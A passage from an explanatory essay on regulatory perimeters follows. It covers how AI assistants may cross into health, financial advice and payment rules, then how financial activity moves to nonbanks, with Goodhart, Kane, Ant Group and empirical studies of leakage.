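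It is therefore less clear whether ChatGPT Health has entered a regulated category than it was in the search case. OpenAI made the initial judgement itself and did not have to wait for a regulator, because a company does not need the FDA's permission to launch software that falls outside the device definition. The FDA can disagree later, but it would have to look at what the assistant does in practice. The answer may also differ between countries. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* reported that OpenAI initially left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which have their own device rules.

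### When an answer becomes financial advice

In Britain, a business generally needs authorisation from the FCA to advise people on buying, selling or holding particular investments. General information does not count as advice, so an assistant can explain what an index fund is. If it tells a 58-year-old to sell one named fund and buy another, it has probably given the kind of advice that the rules cover. It makes little difference that software wrote the answer, since firms already provide automated investment advice under these rules. It is harder to say whether the developer of a general chatbot is in the business of giving such advice when a user prompts the chatbot for it.

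Integrations make that question more pressing because an assistant that can read a pension statement can tailor its answer to the person without asking for any details. The connection may also need permission, since showing consumers information from their accounts at other banks is a regulated payment service. A developer could hire an authorised firm to make the connection, but that firm's permission to read account data would not allow either of them to give investment advice.

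Nobody has set a boundary for general assistants as the Commission did for search. In its March 2026 perimeter report, published more than three years after ChatGPT's release, the FCA identified chatbots as an issue at the boundary of its regulation but did not place any product inside or outside it.

The rules for authorised firms changed in April 2026, when Britain introduced "targeted support". A firm with the right permission can now make suggestions designed for groups of customers in similar circumstances, without giving each customer full individual advice. A bank could offer this through its own chatbot. The regime does not protect someone who follows a general assistant's suggestion, and that person may have no access to the Financial Ombudsman Service or the compensation scheme if the suggestion turns out badly.

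### Who is responsible when an agent pays

Agents that spend money raise separate questions about whether the developer needs a licence and who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. In Britain, a developer may need authorisation if its agent starts transfers directly from a user's bank account, because payment initiation is a regulated service. The developer probably does not need authorisation if the agent instead types saved card details into a shop's checkout, although the user may notice no difference.

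Who bears the loss from a disputed payment depends largely on whether the payer consented. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer agreed to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer's bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, but a payer who was grossly negligent can lose that protection. These rules work fairly well when a user approves each purchase, as ChatGPT's wallet feature requires.

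A standing instruction is harder. Suppose a user tells an agent to reorder dog food whenever the price falls below £30, and the agent buys twelve bags. If the user's consent covered whatever the agent chose, the bank can treat the payment as authorised, and the user has to return the bags or complain to the developer. If the agent went beyond the consent, the user has a good argument for a refund from the bank. But the bank may see only a correctly authenticated payment, with no record of the instruction.

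British banks must usually reimburse people, up to a limit, if criminals trick them into making bank transfers. It is unclear whether that protection applies when a malicious web page tricks the agent and the user never sees the payment. A bank might also argue that the user was careless to give software the login details. The 2017 regulations have no separate category for payments that software chose, so the ombudsman and the courts would have to settle these questions one complaint at a time.

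## Why financial activity moves across regulatory lines

OpenAI presumably added search to ChatGPT because users wanted it, and the service then grew into a stricter regulatory category. In finance, by contrast, the rule itself often causes activity to move. When a requirement is costly for a bank or lowers a saver's return, the bank or saver looks for a way to do much the same thing outside the regulatory perimeter.

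### The boundary problem

The British economist Charles Goodhart called the movement of financial activity across regulatory lines the boundary problem. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), he argued that any effective rule penalises the firms it covers relative to those just outside its scope, so business moves to close substitutes that the rule doesn't cover.

*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009), a report that Goodhart co-wrote, follows the process through a boom and a crisis. If a rule makes banks hold safer assets, which earn less, the banks can't pay depositors as much interest. Some depositors then move their money to a higher-paying firm that the rule doesn't cover. The banks try to keep the business by opening connected firms that are also outside the rule. Before 2007, many did this through structured investment vehicles, separate companies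 that held loans and securities off the banks' books.

In a crisis, investors start to doubt the firms outside the regulatory line, which usually have no deposit insurance, and move their money back to the protected banks. The firms they leave have to sell assets quickly at low prices, which makes the remaining investors more nervous. Goodhart (2011), in *The Emerging New Architecture of Financial Regulation*, used this argument against "narrow banking", a proposal to restrict protected banks to very safe assets while leaving other lenders unregulated. Most people would choose the riskier lenders in normal times because they pay more, then run to the narrow banks when trouble started.

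A country could remove the regulatory boundary by regulating every financial firm alike or regulating none, but the 2009 report considers uniform regulation incompatible with a market economy and no regulation politically unacceptable. A government could instead forbid banks to lend to unregulated firms, but a foreign bank might then lend to them. *Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) therefore treats the frontier between countries, where the law changes, as a second boundary.

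Some movement is tolerable and may even show that a rule works. The 2009 report suggests that if banks are not trying to avoid a rule, it may be having no effect. The report also argues that regulators mainly need to stop the most important institutions from failing, and can let other firms make risky loans. It gives the example of Canary Wharf, a London office development financed by foreign banks instead of British ones. This argument is weaker when regulated banks have promised backup credit to firms outside the regulations, as many had by 2007, because the losses can then return to the banks.

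### When moving is worth the cost

A simple condition describes the decision. Let R be what the rule costs a customer or firm over a year, S the cost of switching, and L the value of whatever it loses by leaving the perimeter, such as deposit insurance. Activity moves when

R > S + L.

Suppose a saver has $10,000 in a bank that may pay no more than 5% interest, while a fund outside the rule pays 12%. The rule costs the saver $700 a year. If the paperwork costs $50 and the saver values deposit insurance and a local branch at $150, moving costs $200 and is clearly worthwhile. If the fund paid only 6%, the rule would cost $100 and the saver would stay. A saver with $500 would stay even at 12%, because the extra $35 wouldn't cover the paperwork.

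The condition also explains why money returns to banks in a panic. The same saver may now value deposit insurance at $1,000 instead of a small part of $150. That is more than the extra $700 from staying in the fund plus another $50 of paperwork, so the saver moves the money back to the bank.

The American economist Edward Kane (1984) worked through a firm's version of this decision in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition*. In his example, a rule stops one firm from selling two products together, such as bank accounts and insurance. Producing them separately costs 10. Producing them jointly costs 8, but getting around the rule adds 3, for a total of 11, so firms obey. Better computers then cut the cost of joint production to 7 and the cost of avoidance to 2. The total falls to 9, and firms start to get around the rule even though its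 text has not changed.

### Kane's cycle of rules and avoidance

When firms avoid a rule, regulators usually respond with a new one, which firms then try to avoid. Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, calls this cycle the regulatory dialectic. Kane distinguishes avoidance, which means obeying the words of a rule while defeating some of its purpose, from evasion, which means breaking the rule.

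In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) assumed that bank managers adapt faster than banking agencies, and used this to explain why US rules became much less effective in the 1960s and 1970s. The gap in speed grows when technology and markets change quickly, because firms then respond sooner while regulators, less sure what is happening, take longer.

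Delay also makes an avoidance scheme harder to undo. Kane's 2012 paper describes CDARS, a network that splits a large deposit among many banks to keep each piece under the federal insurance limit. One depositor could insure up to $50 million, and more than 3,000 institutions had joined. Kane argues that heavy use gives such a scheme something like squatters' rights, because authorities are reluctant to take away a service that many firms and customers rely on.

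Competition between regulators adds to the pressure. By Kane's count in 1984, a US deposit institution could choose among as many as 120 combinations of charter type and chartering authority. An agency that lost too many institutions to its rivals had a reason to relax its rules.

Kane's cycle fits US banking history well, but it doesn't predict timing, and one round may look quite different from the next. In *Has the Regulatory Cycle Weakened?*, Albers, Nützenadel and Scheib examined a related cycle, in which deregulation leads to crisis and crisis to new regulation, across 14 countries over a century. They found that deregulation went with greater appetite for risk and faster credit growth, but that governments' responses to crises changed significantly over time.

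### Price: deposit caps and money market funds

For about half a century, US banks could not compete freely on interest rates. The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on checking accounts, according to the policy magazine Regulation (1981), and regulators capped the rates on savings accounts. The caps did little harm to savers while market rates were low. But in the 1970s, inflation pushed market rates up, and savings accounts still paid only a little over 5%.

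Money market funds offered savers a way around the caps, because a fund is not a bank. A fund pools savers' money, buys short-term debt such as Treasury bills, and passes on the interest after fees. Customers could usually withdraw at short notice, and many funds let them write checks, so they gave up little except deposit insurance. The Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Banking Deregulation* reports that total investment in the funds rose from $4 billion in 1978 to $185 billion at the end of 1981. Growth was particularly fast as more funds opened to individual investors.

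Banks and savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, wanted the government to restrain the funds. Congress mostly relaxed the caps on savings rates instead. FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation*, a history by the US deposit insurer, explains that a 1980 law began to phase out the caps, partly to help banks compete with the funds and partly because the caps penalised small savers. A 1982 law created a new bank account that could compete directly with the funds. The authority to cap savings rates expired on 31 March 1986, according to *Final Amendments to Regulation D, Reserve Requirements of Depository Institutions* (1986), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas sent to its member banks.

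Money market funds shrank in 1983, the first full year of the new bank accounts. This is fairly good evidence that the caps had caused much of the earlier outflow. But the funds recovered and outlived the caps, so some savers must have had other reasons to use them.

Contrary to part of the usual account, Kane blames the savings and loan associations' outflows on restrictions on their lending, since they could raise as much money as they wanted through large certificates of deposit. An association whose old mortgages earned 7% could hardly afford to pay depositors 12%, even if the law allowed it. On this view, removing the caps on deposit rates could help savers without making the associations much healthier.

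The flow reversed a generation later, in September 2008, when investors pulled their money out of many money market funds after one of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, could not repay its investors in full. The Treasury then temporarily guaranteed the funds. In their 2009 report, Goodhart and his coauthors expected such rescues to recur, because once enough voters have money in a type of firm, they will demand protection and get it. Savers who expect a rescue give up less protection by leaving the banks, so the next outflow may be larger.

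### Definition: the banks that dropped one feature

A firm can also avoid a rule by changing just enough to fall outside the rule's definition. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, the Federal Reserve regulates companies that own banks and restricts their other businesses. The Supreme Court's 1986 judgment in the Dimension Financial case, published by FindLaw, traces how Congress defined "bank" for the Act.

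The 1956 definition covered nearly every bank, including industrial banks, which offered limited checking services and which the Federal Reserve saw no reason to cover. In 1966, Congress therefore narrowed the definition to institutions whose depositors had a legal right to withdraw their money on demand. In 1970, it also excluded institutions that did not make commercial loans. Both amendments spared firms that seemed harmless, but together they meant that an institution counted as a bank only if it both took demand deposits and made commercial loans.

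Companies could now own something very like a bank, as long as it didn't offer both ordinary checking accounts and commercial loans. Some of these "nonbank banks" made commercial loans but offered NOW accounts, which worked like checking accounts except that the institution kept a seldom-used right to demand notice before a withdrawal. Others offered ordinary checking accounts but bought companies' short-term debt on the open market instead of making commercial loans. Owners of nonbank banks could combine banking with other businesses and, at least in principle, operate in several states where the law would have kept an ordinary bank out.

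They gave up little in return. Kane noted in 1984 that a nonbank bank could still take federally insured savings deposits. In the condition, L was close to zero, and S was often just the cost of rewriting an account's terms or selling some loans.

The regulators disagreed about what to do. The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, approved the first nonbank bank in 1982, then paused new approvals in April 1983 to give Congress time to act. In December 1983, the Federal Reserve tried to close the gap by itself, with new definitions that covered accounts that were payable on demand "as a matter of practice" and purchases of companies' short-term debt. The Comptroller resumed approvals in November 1984 and received more than 250 applications within a few months, according to the FDIC history.

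In January 1986, the Supreme Court struck down the Federal Reserve's definitions of demand deposits and commercial loans, without dissent. It accepted that NOW accounts generally served the same purpose as checking accounts, and that there was much to be said for regulating firms that did the same job as banks. But Congress had listed particular transactions instead of defining banks by that job, and the statute required a legal right to withdraw on demand, which a customary practice of paying on demand did not satisfy. The Court also noted that during the 1970s the Federal Reserve itself had not treated purchases of commercial paper and similar debt as commercial lending. It held that only Congress could change the statutory definition if it was inadequate.

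The *Competitive Equality Banking Act*, which Congress passed in August 1987, treats any institution with federal deposit insurance as a bank, subject to a list of exceptions. An uninsured institution still counts if it both takes checkable deposits and makes commercial loans. This trigger was shrewd because it ties the duties of a bank to the benefit that owners most wanted to keep. Dropping a product line no longer helps an insured institution avoid those duties, and it would lose many of its depositors if it gave up insurance.

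The fix came five years after the first national charter, and it let owners of 55 existing nonbank banks keep them without becoming regulated bank holding companies. In return, those banks could not take up new activities or, after the first year, increase their assets by more than 7% a year.

The 1987 Act also exempted certain industrial banks, and companies still use that exemption. *New Bank Applications and Approvals*, a list from the trade association NAIB, shows an approved application for GM Financial Bank and pending ones from Nissan and the consumer lender Affirm. This is roughly what Kane's cycle would predict, though Congress wrote the exemption deliberately.

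### Added functions: Ant Group

Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, crossed several regulatory lines by adding services for its existing customers. Alibaba, the online shopping company, launched Alipay in 2004 to hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrived. This helped strangers trust each other enough to trade and had little to do with banking rules. Alipay received a payment licence from China's central bank in 2011.

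In June 2013 Alipay added Yu'e Bao, which let users move spare cash from their payment accounts into a money market fund, with a minimum of one yuan, and still spend it through the app. By early 2014 the fund was paying more than 6%, while Chinese banks, whose deposit rates the central bank capped, paid about 0.35% on demand deposits. At its peak in early 2018, the fund held about 1.7 trillion yuan (roughly $270 billion) and was the largest money market fund in the world.

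Ant also moved into consumer credit in 2014 and 2015, with Huabei for purchases and Jiebei for cash loans. It could judge borrowers, including people who had never had a credit card, partly from their payment histories. Ant's 2020 prospectus reported a consumer credit balance of about 1.7 trillion yuan that June. Ant held only about 2% of all the credit it had arranged, including loans to small businesses, on its own balance sheet. Banks and other investors had funded the rest, while Ant found the borrowers, assessed them and collected fees.

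Ant funded only about 2% of its consumer loans itself, so rules that make lenders hold capital against their own loans had little effect on it, although it largely decided who got credit. On 2 November 2020, Chinese regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders like Ant to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Applied to all of Ant's consumer loans, that would have raised its own funding from about 35 billion yuan to about 500 billion. The next day, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, worth about $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start.

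In April 2021, regulators told Ant to become a financial holding company under central bank supervision, move its consumer lending into a licensed firm, and reduce the size of Yu'e Bao. In July 2023 they fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan. The authorities had known about each service from the start, but they had tolerated, and at times welcomed, an innovation that served people the state banks had neglected. By 2020 it was too large to treat as an experiment.

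### Avoidance and ordinary growth

Activity can cross a regulatory line without anyone trying to avoid a rule. A useful test is whether it would have moved without the rule. Nonbank bank activity usually would not have. A right to demand notice has little purpose except its legal effect if the institution almost never uses it, and applications surged when a regulator reopened the gap. But the definition of a bank also left out firms with ordinary reasons for their limited services. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 1,200 industrial banks and industrial loan companies among the limited-purpose institutions that had served consumers for many years.

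Regulation explains only part of Ant's growth. Alipay would probably have grown under almost any banking rules, because online shoppers needed a safe way to pay. Yu'e Bao owed much of its early appeal to capped deposit rates, as the American funds had a generation earlier. Ant also deliberately adjusted its lending business. After regulators began in late 2017 to count securitised loans (loans packaged and sold to investors) towards small lenders' borrowing limits, Ant relied more on loans that banks funded directly. The 2020 draft then targeted those joint loans, completing a fairly clear round of Kane's cycle.

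The reason activity moved affects which remedy will work. If a rule pushed the activity out, relaxing the rule can bring some of it back, as the new American bank accounts did in 1983. Making compliance cheaper for banks would have done little to stop Alipay's growth in payments, so regulators who wanted control over that growth had to extend their rules to Alipay. Dávila and Walther (2022) show that how strict a rule should be depends on how strongly unregulated activity responds to it, and that response will be weaker when the activity is growing for other reasons.

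The reason an activity moves across a regulatory line also affects whether the people involved are aware of the line. A company that designs an account to fall just outside a definition has read the definition closely and probably has legal advice about it. The recruiters who connected their assistant to applicants' files wanted to save time, and they may not have known they were near a regulatory line.

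## How much financial activity moved

Nonbanks hold about half of the world's financial assets. Their growth alone is weak evidence that strict bank rules drive business away, although people often cite it as proof. To measure a rule's effect, economists have studied single markets, where they can compare banks that the rule affected heavily with banks it barely affected.

### The nonbank share of global assets

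The latest worldwide figures come from the *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial regulators. Nonbanks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51.0% of all financial assets. Banks held 38.0%, and central banks and public institutions held the rest. Nonbank assets grew by 9.4% that year, twice as fast as banks' assets, which raised the nonbank share by about 1.5 percentage points.

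This total includes pension funds, insurers and funds that only own shares, most of which do little that a bank would otherwise do. The FSB publishes a narrower measure of nonbanks whose credit business may carry bank-like risks, such as money market funds and finance companies. Nonbanks in this narrower group held $76.3 trillion, or 15.4% of the total.

Price changes also affect funds' share of financial assets. Suppose banks hold $50 of loans and funds hold $50 of stocks. If stock prices rise by 20%, the funds' share of the total rises from 50% to nearly 55%, even though no money has moved. Something similar happened in 2024, when equity funds grew by 22.4% and higher valuations accounted for more than 85% of the increase. By contrast, more than 85% of bond funds' growth was new money from investors. But even new money may reflect higher savings or falling interest rates rather than a rule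 that pushed it out of banks.

Over a longer period the trend disappears. Between 2018 and 2023, banks' assets grew by 6.3% a year and nonbanks' by 5.9%, so the nonbank share fell slightly while banks were subject to much of the regulation that followed the 2008 crisis.

### Mortgages

In the United States, nonbanks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to separate two explanations. Banks faced more regulation after the crisis, but online lenders were also growing quickly and might have won customers under any rules. ("Shadow bank" is the usual term in this literature for a nonbank lender.)

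Buchak and colleagues studied four burdens that fell mainly on traditional banks:

- higher capital requirements
- the regulatory treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a firm to collect borrowers' payments for a fee
- lawsuits over mortgages
- a change of supervisor for some lenders after the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision

These burdens were heavier in some parts of the country than in others. Banks lost the most business in those places, as we would expect if regulation mattered. Nonbanks took over some of that business.

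The regional comparison is fairly good evidence that the burdens on banks caused them to retreat, because an online application works the same way everywhere and so can't easily explain why banks retreated more in some places than in others. The evidence is weaker if the places where banks faced the heaviest burdens also had the worst housing busts, which could have changed who wanted to lend there.

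The study's best-known numbers come from a separate mathematical model of the mortgage market, which attributes roughly 60% of nonbank growth to regulation and 30% to technology. The split depends on assumptions about how borrowers choose between lenders, and it changed slightly as the work progressed. A May 2017 draft attributed up to 55% to regulation and 35% to technology, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*. It seems safe to say that regulation accounted for somewhat more than half of the growth, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

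Online lenders charged interest rates 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher than other lenders did, or about $450 more a year on a $300,000 loan. The paper's explanation is that online lenders appear to offer a better product. Borrowers who pay extra for better service would probably have left banks under the old rules too, which supports the view that technology played a real role in the shift away from banks.

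The nonbank share of lending grew unevenly. Buchak and colleagues note in their slides that the largest nonbank lenders left the market immediately after the crisis. The nonbank share grew again only in the years that followed. The online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support much of the US mortgage market. Without these companies, nonbanks would have had to find other investors for their loans or keep the loans themselves, and much less business might have moved out of banks.

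The 60% figure is therefore specific to one market and one period. In a later paper, originally called *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak and colleagues found that central bank bond-buying and other disruptions in the market where lenders sell their mortgages affect lending significantly more than changes in capital requirements do.

### Corporate loans and capital rules

A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of its business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Regulators usually express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $8 of capital and $100 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8%. If the minimum rises to 10%, the bank can raise another $2 of capital or, often more easily, sell loans until its risk-weighted assets fall to $80.

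*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) uses confidential US supervisory records to show who bought those loans. The records cover syndicated loans, which several lenders make together to one company, and list every lender's share of each loan each year. This shows when a bank sells and who owns the loan afterwards. Nonbanks' share of one common type, the term loan, rose from about 20% in 1993 to 70% in 2014.

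To rule out the possibility that banks with little capital sell more loans simply because they lent to weaker companies, Irani and colleagues compared banks that owned pieces of the same loan in the same year. These banks all lent to the same borrower, so its troubles can't explain why one sells and another doesn't. Banks with less capital sold more, but the difference was small. A capital ratio one percentage point lower raised the chance of a sale by about 0.16 percentage points, while banks reduced 37% of their holdings in a typical year. The effect was about three times as large for loans that examiners had criticised, which tie up more capital.

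The paper also compares whole loans. When the average capital ratio of a loan's banks was 2.1 percentage points lower (one standard deviation), nonbanks' share of the loan was 3.25 percentage points higher, compared with an average share of 23.1%. This is weaker evidence that lower bank capital caused the difference, because the borrowers on different loans may differ in ways that weren't recorded.

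A surprise regulatory proposal in June 2012 provided a better test. Banks already knew the outline of Basel III, the international agreement that raised capital requirements after the financial crisis. But the version US regulators proposed was stricter in places, particularly for banks that owned a lot of mortgage servicing rights. Some banks now faced a larger capital shortfall than others with similar capital, for reasons that had little to do with their corporate loans.

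Each extra percentage point of shortfall raised the chance that a bank would sell part of a loan over the next quarter by about 0.4 percentage points, when the average chance was 2.5%. Nonbanks' share of the affected loans also rose, but the size of the increase is less clear. A footnote in the paper gives 9.5 percentage points for each point of shortfall, while the coefficient in its results implies only about 0.1 points. The smaller figure fits the modest increase in sales much better.

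Capital rules explain only part of the 50-point rise since 1993, as Irani and colleagues say themselves. Nonbanks' growth sped up between 2002 and 2006, well before Basel III. Much of it came from collateralised loan obligations, vehicles that buy many corporate loans and sell claims on them to investors. Irani and colleagues also cite work by Neuhann and Saidi, who argue that *loosening* the limits on banks' activities helped nonbanks gain market share.

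Which loans moved depended heavily on what nonbanks could do. When US banks sold pieces of term loans, nonbanks bought them about two-thirds of the time. Credit lines let a company borrow whenever it needs cash, so the lender needs ready money, which banks are better placed to provide. About 92% of credit line sales went to other banks, and having less capital made no clear difference to whether a bank sold them.

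### Banks that lend to their replacements

A bank can keep much of a loan's risk even after the loan moves elsewhere. In March 2013, US regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. It warned that debt above six times a company's annual earnings raised concerns in most industries. Banks changed little at first. Their share of new loans to risky companies fell notably only after regulators published answers to common questions in November 2014, which made clear that they were serious about the guidance.

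Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, found that the largest and most closely supervised banks cut back the most and that nonbanks took over some of the business. Nonbanks also borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans. The evidence doesn't trace individual dollars from banks through nonbanks to companies. Irani and colleagues, citing the study, say only that nonbanks "may have" funded their lending this way.

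If they did, the banks would still be somewhat safer than before. Suppose a bank stops making a $100 million loan and instead lends $60 million to a fund that makes it. If the borrower defaults, the fund's investors bear the first $40 million of losses, and the bank loses money only if losses exceed that. But the bank now also depends on the fund's other investments, which it may know much less about than it knew about the original borrower.

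The same question applies to private credit, in which nonbanks lend directly to companies on negotiated terms. Regulators know little about its size. When the FSB asked its members for figures, those that could answer identified about $0.5 trillion, while estimates from commercial data are around $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The regulators had no standard definition of private credit. They also could not always tell whether a fund had made a loan or bought it from a bank, which economists would need to know to measure migration.

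Many private credit funds don't let investors withdraw early and have little debt of their own, so they are less exposed to a run than the money market funds of 2008. The companies they lend to may still be deeply in debt. The FSB also describes how nonbanks keep deposits at banks and buy banks' bonds, while banks lend to nonbanks, so trouble at either can spread to the other. Nonbanks' total borrowing grew by 6.9% in 2024, compared with 4.3% for banks, but the nonbank figure includes borrowing from lenders other than banks.

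Business that actually leaves the banks can still cause trouble in a crisis. Irani and colleagues found that loans outstanding just before 2008 suffered larger cuts in credit and steeper price falls if they had more nonbank funding. A one-standard-deviation increase in the nonbank share accounted for about 19% of the average fall in loan prices through 2008. The effects were stronger where the nonbanks had fragile funding, as hedge funds and securities dealers often did. These are associations, and the paper does not claim that nonbank lending is harmful overall, since it may also make credit cheaper in normal times.

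### Leakage from British capital requirements

Leakage is the part of a rule's intended effect that is lost when activity moves to firms the rule doesn't cover. It is hard to measure because regulators usually change capital requirements for every bank at once, often in response to the same economic conditions that affect lending. Britain was an exception from 1998 to 2007, when its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank and revised it from time to time. These minimums ranged from 8% to 23% of risk-weighted assets.

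*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) uses 132 of these changes and data on 104 banks that were subject to the FSA's requirements and 173 British branches of foreign banks that were not. A foreign bank's British subsidiary is a legally separate company and had to follow the FSA's minimum, while a branch is part of the foreign bank and followed its home country's rules, which typically required 8%. A subsidiary and a branch could therefore compete for the same borrower under different requirements.

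When the FSA raised a bank's minimum capital requirement by one percentage point, the bank's growth in lending to businesses outside finance fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. Foreign branches lent more when the regulated banks they competed with faced higher requirements, offsetting about a third of the cut in lending.

The main threat to this result is that the FSA might have raised requirements at banks whose loans were going bad, and those banks would have lent less anyway. Aiyar and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. The FSA's reviews concentrated on organisation, systems and reporting, and changes in a bank's loan losses did not predict changes in its requirement. The estimated effect on lending barely changed when they accounted for past losses.

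The estimate of one third may understate total leakage, because companies could also issue bonds or borrow from nonbanks or lenders abroad. Aiyar and colleagues expected local branches to be the strongest substitute, since business lending depends on knowing the borrower. The result comes from a decade without a recession, in a financial centre with unusually many foreign branches. A country with fewer of them might see less leakage of this kind. The branches were also banks, supervised by other countries, so the study measures movement across a national boundary, not movement to nonbanks.

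### Banks just below a size threshold

A firm can also avoid a rule by staying small. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial law passed after the 2008 crisis, placed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and heavier ones on those with more than $50 billion. Congress raised the $50 billion threshold in 2018. A cap on fees also reduced the debit card income of banks above $10 billion.

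A bank that crosses such a line pays the whole cost at once. Suppose a bank earns 1% a year on $9.9 billion in assets, or $99 million, and crossing the line would cost it $15 million a year. At $10.1 billion it would earn only $86 million, and it would have to reach $11.4 billion to earn $99 million again. The bank therefore has a reason to stay just below the line or to grow well past it, and the quickest way to grow that much is to buy another bank.

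Economists have found signs of both responses. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) compared banks near the two thresholds with other banks, before and after the Act, and found that those just below a threshold slowed their growth. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti found that banks approaching a threshold became more likely to buy another bank.

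Slower growth just below a threshold is better evidence of deliberate avoidance than a rising nonbank share, because few other things would cause it at a round number that had no special importance before the Act. It is less useful for measuring migration, because relatively few banks are close to either threshold at any time, especially the higher one. The studies also follow banks, not their customers, so they can't show whether the loans a bank turned down went to a smaller bank or a nonbank, or were never made.

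### Size, speed and returning risk

The main estimates can't be averaged because they measure different things. In the mortgage study, regulation explains 60% of nonbanks' growth. In the British study, other firms replaced a third of the lending that was cut. A rule could cause most of the growth of a small nonbank sector and still lose very little of its effect.

The studies agree that only some of the lending moved. Foreign branches replaced about a third of the lost lending in Britain, and American nonbanks filled only some of the gaps that banks left in the mortgage market. Regulators would therefore overestimate how much a rule had reduced lending if they looked only at banks, and might conclude that it had achieved nothing if they looked only at nonbanks. Seru (2019), who co-wrote the mortgage study, argued in a lecture that policymakers need to analyse the effects on banks and nonbanks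 together.

The size of the first reaction also varies widely. Irani and colleagues cite an estimate by Berrospide and Edge that a one-point rise in US capital requirements cut the growth of banks' business lending by 1.4 points, far less than the 5.7 to 8 points in Britain. The British figure may be higher partly because the FSA set requirements bank by bank, so customers could go to a rival whose requirement hadn't changed.

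Activity moved fastest where another firm was ready to take it. US banks began selling corporate loans in an established market within a quarter of the 2012 proposal. British lending adjusted over about a year. The leveraged-lending guidance took some 20 months to have much effect, mostly because banks doubted that regulators meant to enforce it. Nonbanks took years to grow in the mortgage market, perhaps because online lenders had to build their businesses first.

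There is much less evidence on how much risk returned to the regulated sector. Nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the 2013 guidance, and online mortgage lenders relied on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so some risk clearly can return. But none of these studies estimates the fraction, and regulators can't yet estimate it either because they can't reliably identify private credit lenders in their own data.

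## How financial regulators redrew their lines, and what applies to AI

When lending moves to nonbanks, a regulator whose rules cover only banks can respond in several ways. It can write rules for lending that apply to anyone who lends. It can put duties on whole firms, based on all their business. It can also designate individual firms, so that stricter rules cover only those whose failure would do serious damage.

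### Rules for activities and rules for firms

Activity-based rules have an appealing slogan: "same activity, same risk, same regulation". If banks and apps must follow the same rules for home loans, a lender can't avoid those rules by operating as an app instead of a bank.

Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) argue in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* that the slogan is too simple. The three economists, who worked at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), sort rules by what they constrain. An activity-based rule, such as a cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home, limits one activity without regard to the rest of the firm. An entity-based rule depends on several parts of a firm's business at once. A bank's capital requirement is entity-based because it compares how the bank funds itself with what it lends.

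Their main objection is that some risks come from a combination of activities. Suppose a firm has $10 in cash and $98 in long-term loans. It has raised $8 from shareholders and $100 from customers who can withdraw at any time. If customers withdraw $30 in a week, the firm pays out its cash and has to raise another $20 by selling loans. At a rushed price of 70 cents on the dollar, it must sell about $28.60 of loans and loses about $8.60, which is more than the $8 the shareholders put in.

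Every one of those loans may have been sound. The danger comes from funding long-term loans with money that customers can withdraw early. The risk is much lower for a fund whose investors can't withdraw early, or for a firm that offers withdrawable accounts but keeps the money in Treasury bills. Regulators could easily miss the danger if they wrote separate rules for lending and for accounts.

Activity-based rules work better where an activity can fail by itself. An outage at a payment service hurts shoppers whether or not the provider also makes loans, so regulators can set technical standards for payments without considering the provider's other business. Even then, Borio and colleagues don't think regulators should always treat competitors equally. A firm that handles most of a country's payments would do more damage in an outage than a small rival, which is a reason to hold it to a stricter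 standard.

Each approach leaves a different gap, which IMF staff (2014) illustrated with a grid of firms and activities. A firm can avoid rules that cover one activity by switching to another, while rules that cover one type of firm no longer reach an activity if it moves to a different type.

Large technology companies may combine payments and lending with data from shopping or social media. Borio and colleagues consider activity-based rules a natural starting point for these companies but generally not enough. They suggest the companies may need to put their financial business in separate subsidiaries under a holding company, similar to what Chinese regulators ordered Ant Group to do. Another BIS paper, *Fintech regulation* (2021), also finds a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules.

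The economist Gustavo Pessoa puts more weight on activities in *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Pessoa wants an activity-based layer across the existing supervisors because a shock can start with a fund's margin call and reach a bank through credit lines. But Pessoa would keep the special rules for banks, and Borio and colleagues recommend using both kinds of rule together, so they disagree less than it first appears.

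### The US power to designate firms

In 2008, the insurer AIG and the investment bank Lehman Brothers endangered the wider financial system, although neither was a commercial bank and nobody effectively supervised either group as a whole. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards if the firm's distress, or the size or mix of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. According to the Council's 2026 Federal Register notice, this designation needs the votes of two-thirds of serving members, including the Secretary, who therefore has a veto.

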